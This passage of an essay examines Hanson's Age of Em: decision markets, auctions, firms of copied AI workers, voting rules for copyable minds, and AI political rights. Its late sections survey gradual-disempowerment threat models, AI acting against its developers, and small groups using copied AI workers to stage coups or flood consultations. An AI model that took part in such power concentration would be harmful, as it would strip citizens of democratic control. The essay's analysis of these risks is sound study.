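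Use of decision markets is growing from a small base. Galaxy counted 62 decisions across nine decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) by early 2025. DAOs are online groups that manage shared funds through software, usually by votes of token holders. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* reported that decision markets controlled $50.5 million across 22 DAOs.

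These markets may also need supervisors. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how someone could word a proposal so that the market favours it even though it creates no matching value. Human reviewers can block such proposals, but they could also approve their own and reject everyone else's. Velora's *PIP-72* proposes a more cautious trial in which markets only advise, recommending a proposal if they estimate a benefit of at least one percent. This is closer to the advisory role Hanson gives decision markets in government than to a city bound to follow them.

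### Wealth and purpose

Auctions favour people with money. If B in the plot example has 600 to spend and C has 50, B's bid of 6 is one percent of its money and C's bid of 5 is ten percent. B's bid counts for more even if C needs its plot far more. Hanson expects wages to be more equal among ems than among humans, which would make bids a better guide to need among workers. But he expects cities, firms and clans to be more unequal, and a coalition of rich clans could outbid almost anyone.

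A few wealthy people can still dominate a process that is open to everyone. Fortune (2026) cites a report about Polymarket, a betting site that sends disputed outcomes to a vote of token holders. Anyone can vote, but a few large holders often determine the result. Wealth should matter less in a decision market, because a rich trader who pushes a price the wrong way gives anyone who knows better a chance to profit. That protection is weak when few people trade. In a market with only $70,000 of trading, one determined person could move the price cheaply.

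Scott Alexander liked the book but raises a broader doubt in *Book Review: Age of Em*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Hanson often predicts that competition will lead ems to adopt the best institutions. Alexander calls this "a dangerous assumption for futurology" and compares it to the engineer John Watkins's 1900 prediction that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient.

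The history of combinatorial auctions supports Alexander. Helsinki began using them for bus services in 1997, and Palacios-Huerta and colleagues consider them a success. They ended in 2010, when a regional body took over and its software apparently could not handle them. Hanson could reply that em cities would face harsher competition than Helsinki did. But that would help only if cities with worse institutions lost residents or money to their rivals before their rulers entrenched themselves.

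Alexander also asks whom such an economy would serve. He imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and other automated companies replace its customers. Each step is profitable, but the resulting economy grows without benefiting anyone, and Alexander calls it "utterly pointless". He sees ems as an early stage of this process. An employer could adjust ems' minds with the equivalent of strong stimulants, or control the reward centres of their brains, until they wanted only to finish the task at hand.

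A decision market with profit as its goal would favour any of these changes that raised profits. In Hanson's world, those profits would at least go to owners such as clans, retired ems and humans, who can spend them on things they enjoy. Long-term influence, the other goal Hanson suggests for cities, is more worrying. A city that pursued it consistently would put all its earnings into further growth, much like the economy Alexander describes.

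### Firms of copied AI workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar forecast in his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, but with future AI systems in place of ems. These systems can do almost anything a human can, and Patel says he is 25 percent sure his picture is roughly right. Such a firm could copy its best engineer a million times or reproduce a whole successful team. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every product.

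Among Patel's AI workers, a central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and later absorb what they had learned, which Hanson's ems cannot do. Patel expects this to end the conflict between employees' aims and the company's. But copying only preserves the aims of the original, so a firm that trained its first manager badly would have the same fault in every office.

Patel explains firm size with Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because organising some work internally costs less than buying it on the market. Copies that communicate almost perfectly would lower internal costs, so firms would grow. He does not think one firm must take over everything, because internal plans can drift from what customers want, and profits and losses correct them.

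Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could never gather the local knowledge scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI can record more of that knowledge and process more of it in one place. In their model, a firm has N local managers, and headquarters can handle the assets of K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could produce without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more than local ownership if

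λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)].

With 100 managers, an α of 0.2 and a headquarters that can handle only ten managers' assets, central ownership is sure to be the better arrangement once coordination multiplies the value of effort by a little over 12. If AI allows headquarters to handle all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They add that concentrated economic power can lead to concentrated political power. Communication delays, rare situations and laws that require human decisions could slow these changes.

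Central planning of this kind would reduce but not eliminate the need for Hanson's auctions. A planner with enough computing power could work out the best use of every plot if it knew what each was worth to every bidder, but B and C would still have reasons to misstate what they would pay. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may always struggle to learn people's preferences perfectly.

Patel expects the conflict between managers and shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know nearly everything about their firm while outside shareholders would know as little as they do now. A decision market on whether to replace the managers would help only if some traders knew things the managers had kept from the shareholders. An em shareholder could send a spur, a copy of itself, into a safe to inspect the books, but human shareholders can't do this because they can't copy themselves.

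## Votes for minds that can be copied

Equal voting works among humans partly because nobody can produce new voters in time for an election. Raising a child to voting age takes eighteen years, and the child might not vote the way the parents do. An em can make a copy of itself almost at once, and the copy starts with all the original's opinions.

Differences in speed make this worse. An em's cost is proportional to its speed, so the money that runs one kilo-em for a day could instead run 1,000 ems at human speed, or a million milli-ems at one-thousandth of human speed. The table shows how many votes a clan would get for that money under two voting rules.

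| What the clan runs | Number of ems | Votes if each em has one | Votes weighted by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilo-ems | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Human-speed ems | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Milli-ems | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose an em costs c to run at human speed and cs to run at s times human speed. A clan with budget B can then run B/(cs) ems at speed s. If each em has one vote, the clan gets the most votes by running its ems as slowly as it can. If each em has s votes, s cancels out, and the clan has B/c votes however it divides its hardware.

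The same budget would run a billion voters at a millionth of human speed, the bottom of Hanson's range, though each would have less than three seconds of thought a month. Slow ems could dominate elections even if nobody cheated. Hanson expects ems to retire once their minds become too inflexible to compete, and slow retirement is cheap. One kilo-em worker costs as much as a million milli-em retirees, so a city with equal votes could easily end up governed by its retirees.

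A clan could also create voters just for polling day. If an em at human speed costs a dollar an hour to run, running a million extra voters for one hour would cost a million dollars.

### Weighting votes by speed

Speed-weighted voting removes the advantage of running slow ems, and there is also a case that it is fairer. In *Ideas wanted* (June 2013), Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, asked readers of the forum LessWrong how democracy might work among ems. One reader pointed out that an em at ten times human speed would live through forty subjective years of a four-year government. A kilo-em would live through 4,000. Fast ems have to put up with a bad law for longer, which gives them some claim to a larger say.

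Hanson cautions that the system requires intrusive monitoring. Ems can change speed by changing hardware, so a declared speed is unreliable unless somebody checks it. An electricity meter would give a rough estimate of speed, but computers that run no ems also use electricity, so an inspector would sometimes have to look inside the hardware. Most ems would object for fear of mind theft, since anyone with full access to a running mind may be able to copy it.

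*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes an inspector that might help. A digital mind would get full access to a private computer, report whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories of the visit. Its source code could be open for everyone to check. The same inspector could report speeds. Bostrom and Shulman add that cryptography may make some things easier to hide.

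Speed-weighting also ties votes to spending on hardware. One of Armstrong's readers said it roughly meant "more power to rich people", and another replied that the rich probably have cheaper ways to buy influence. The price of a majority depends on when the city measures speed. Suppose a clan has 40 percent of the votes in a city whose ems spend $1 million a day on hardware. To win a majority, the clan must raise the city's total hardware spending by a little over 20 percent. If the city measures speeds only on election day, and there is spare hardware to rent, this costs about $200,000. If the city averages speeds over thirty days, the price rises to about $6 million, but inspectors have to watch everybody for the whole month.

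Shareholders already vote in proportion to what they own, so weighting votes by speed would seem familiar in an em firm. In a city it would favour clans with capital. If two clans each spend their entire wages of 100 on hardware, and one also spends 150 in dividends on it, that clan has 250 votes to the other's 100.

### Other ways to count copies

Another suggestion in the discussion was to split votes. Everyone who has a vote today keeps it, and anyone who makes a copy shares their voting power with the copy. An em that copies itself once leaves two ems with half a vote each, and a second round of copying leaves four with a quarter each. Because copying doesn't change the total number of votes, the balance between parties shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

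The rule makes copying useless as a way to win elections, but it would also leave ems with almost no votes. Hanson expects 1,000 clans to earn most wages. If each clan descends from one human voter, even trillions of members would share only 1,000 votes, while the humans who were never scanned would have several billion. Humans might welcome that, but ems would be doing nearly all the work, including the policing, and would have little reason to accept it. The rule would also need adjusting for spurs, since an em that made ten each morning would otherwise give away ten-elevenths of its vote every day.

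A third suggestion was to make new copies wait for the vote until they had diverged from their originals. One reader observed that parents can teach children their values, but the children cannot vote for 18 years. A delay would at least stop ems from gaining votes by copying themselves just before an election. Other readers replied that ems could be designed not to diverge, and that competition would favour those ems. Tests for divergence would be easy to cheat. If a government went further and specified how copies must differ so that they voted differently, it might as well set the policy itself without a vote.

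The delay also has to be measured by some clock. A kilo-em would live through eighteen subjective years in less than a week, while an em at human speed would still be waiting when Hanson's whole era ended, after a year or two by the calendar. A clan could therefore run its new voters at high speed until they qualified and then slow them down, which brings back the original problem. The wait would also cost a successful clan little, because its copies could earn enough to support themselves in the meantime.

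Some of Armstrong's readers wanted to restrict copying itself. One would have allowed frozen backups but no second running copy. Another compared unrestricted copying to one ethnic group growing a thousand times faster than its neighbours, and noted that people already kill each other over slower shifts of this kind. In the main reply, a reader pointed out that governments have struggled to enforce copyright on music and software, and expected limits on copying minds to produce either a huge majority of unlicensed ems without votes or an illegal underworld that the state would suppress brutally.

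The most inventive proposal would replace voting with a composite leader built from memories that each em contributes. Duplicate memories would count only once, so a thousand nearly identical copies would have little more influence than one. Hanson's ems could not do this because they cannot combine minds.

One commenter in the thread thought that elections let rival groups find out which is stronger without fighting, since a party that loses the count can guess that it would also lose a civil war. Equal votes among ems would measure strength inaccurately, because a million milli-ems can do no more in a day than one kilo-em. Split votes would be even less accurate. Speed-weighted votes would follow the hardware each side controls, which is probably close to its real strength. This helps explain why speed-weighted voting could be stable, but it doesn't show that the rule is just.

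Bostrom and Shulman put forward their propositions tentatively, but they are firm that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, "we must either modify one-person ..." They think that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however each came to exist. But they would let the law limit the political power of copies made by illegal mass replication, because otherwise whoever made the copies would benefit from the crime. They also suggest that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities collectively. A clan with a single block of votes would fit that idea.

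### Whether voters could restrict copying first

The best objection to Hanson's forecast is that voters would have good reason to restrict copying while ems were still few. The first ems will presumably appear in a country that already has voters, courts and police. Those voters could lose their wages and, if each em had an equal vote, their majority.

As with wages, Hanson argues that limits on copying would need global coordination and surveillance. He thinks one country's law would not be enough because places that allowed copying would quickly outgrow those that banned it. Suppose a city with one percent of the world economy allows free copying and doubles its output every month, while everywhere else forbids copying and output there stays flat. Within seven months, the city produces more than the rest of the world combined.

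That calculation assumes the city can get everything it needs. Other countries could refuse to sell it chips or machinery. They would have a good chance of stopping it early on, because the first scans are likely to be expensive and few places would have the equipment. Seven months is a short time for an embargo to work, but the city cannot double every month without factories to build its computers.

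Hanson's answer also supports his claim about voting less well than his claim about wages. Copies abroad can push down a country's wages by doing its citizens' jobs remotely, but the country can protect its elections by controlling its own electoral roll. It could let copies work but deny them votes, or split votes among them, without other governments' agreement. Those workers would then have little or no say in how they are governed.

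The need for surveillance is a weaker obstacle to limiting copies than Hanson suggests. If speed-weighted voting is feasible, inspectors can check the speed of every em in a city, and they can count the copies at the same time. Bostrom and Shulman think governments will need to monitor private computers anyway, because otherwise an owner could secretly create, imprison or torture minds on one. Worldwide agreement remains difficult, but a city that can run speed-weighted elections can enforce a local limit on copying.

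Much therefore depends on Hanson's assumption of light regulation. The arithmetic in the table is correct under any law, but it matters only if copying is cheap and legal and copies can vote. If any of these conditions failed, equal voting could survive, at least formally. Hanson can fairly say that it would be hard to sustain, because human voters would be governing kilo-ems who had lived thousands of years since the last election and who ran the offices and police forces that carried out parliament's decisions.

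### Political rights for AI systems

Companies already run many copies of an AI system at once, and no country lets AI systems vote. Recent writers disagree about whether any country ever should.

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI system could in principle be a person in the political sense without being able to feel anything. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls's view that full members of society need the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what makes a life worth living. They think neither capacity requires sentience. In their view, current systems lack both, and future ones would probably acquire them only if developers deliberately built them in.

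Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour accepting such systems as persons while rethinking what members of a mixed society owe each other. They do not conclude that these systems should have the same rights as humans. Artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them the same person over time, what keeps them in existence and why they cooperate. Voting would be one of the harder things to rethink, because an election needs a definite number of voters. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that a language model running for a few minutes could be a person, because a person exercises the two capacities over a whole life. This would rule out crowds of short-lived AI copies, but it might not rule out spurs, which start their hour of work with decades of memories.

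The case for giving minds political rights is easiest to see with an em. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, a brain emulation whose developer, OpenMind, shapes her values and then sells copies of her labour. It counts denying her a political voice among the wrongs done to her. OpenMind could appoint a welfare officer to defend her interests within the company, but Emma's life also depends on laws and institutions outside the company's control, and copies of her may work in countries where they have no representation. According to the paper, OpenMind's treatment of Emma would need justification even if there were only a one percent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's. A city that accepted these arguments would still have to decide how many votes to give a million copies of Emma.

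The LessWrong post *personhood for digital minds is good* favours giving digital minds legal standing in markets, much as corporations have. It opposes giving them the vote for now, on the grounds that there are no tools yet to deal with "sybil attacks" by copied minds, in which one party poses as many to outvote the rest. The post seems to accept lobbying by digital minds because corporations are already allowed to lobby, though it could help coalitions of digital minds extract favours from the state. Hanson fears that clans could extract such favours too.

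In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) set personhood aside and propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, with checks and balances among the four. States and companies already count as actors without being people, so lawmakers could limit an AI system's power without knowing whether it is conscious or having to count its copies.

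People may never agree about consciousness. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a future in which some people grow attached to AI systems and believe they are conscious, while others find the idea absurd. It recommends continued public deliberation to find terms both sides can accept. If much of that debate happens online, copied minds could distort it long before they could vote.

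### Voters whose work nobody needs

Human voters could also lose influence even if no AI system gets the vote. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that people influence governments both by voting and because governments depend on their participation. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate, even between elections. If AI replaces their labour, this dependence disappears, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that voting then becomes weaker too.

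*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares the result to countries that live on oil revenue. It proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The comparison is helpful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but allow them little political power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. These cases suggest that a government can be generous without being accountable, and that institutions are more likely to survive if they are strong before the revenue arrives.

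In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar described a rich country like Saudi Arabia. Qureshi doubted that Americans would give up voting rights won over decades of campaigning. Hadshar agreed and said she expected elections to continue. In her scenario, parties use AI systems run by large technology companies to choose candidates, and the candidates approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best state handouts. Voters get richer, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe, including whether they think AI deserves rights.

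Hadshar's explanation is that anyone who wants to run Amazon or stage a coup today needs the consent of thousands of people, who can refuse. With enough computing power, a small group could use copied AI workers instead. Hanson's em rulers gain much the same freedom by filling sensitive posts with their own spurs. Among other remedies, Hadshar suggests giving legislatures, courts and journalists access to the best AI systems, so that the executive isn't the only one with them.

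The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes how far this would go. Humans would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital. Even if AI workers earned wages, competition among copies could push those wages down to subsistence, as Hanson argues about ems, and most income would still go to human owners. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent and redistribute the money. The post accepts that most people could lose power, but questions why the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose it too if honest AI advisers could warn them. It guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by AI that does what its developers intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that acts against its developers' intentions.

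Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats the loss of human control as the default outcome even if AI systems do what their users and developers want, because people would keep voluntarily giving the systems more power.

This disagreement matters less to ordinary voters than it seems to, because a country run by forty people is no more democratic than one run by machines. The tax proposal would help voters, but it needs a government that still answers to them, and that is in doubt. The proposal is a much more convincing reason to pass such laws early than to expect a good outcome.

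### Human minds and cheap copies

Hadshar's argument, like Hanson's about wages, depends only on workers being cheap to copy, so it applies whether scanned humans or language models take the jobs. Equal voting also fails for any kind of mind that can be copied, if the law gives each copy a vote and the copies tend to vote alike.

Speed-weighted voting is much more specific to ems. Ems are all human minds, so an hour of experience is roughly comparable between them, and speed is a reasonable measure of how much life each has at stake. AI systems have no such common unit. A large model may use as much hardware to write one page as a small model uses to write a hundred, so weighting votes by hardware rather than pages would favour large models. Neither hardware nor pages would measure how much a law matters to a system, or whether it matters at all.

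The demand for a vote, like clan politics, depends on human feelings. Ems would inherit the feelings of the people scanned, and many would resent being denied a vote. But a company could train an AI system to have no interest in voting. That would make the system easier to exclude, but it wouldn't show that excluding it was fair. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass" that had consented to its own treatment.

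As long as AI systems cannot vote, their owners cannot gain extra votes by copying them. But owners can still use copies to send large numbers of messages to public consultations and legislators, where officials count messages instead of ballots.
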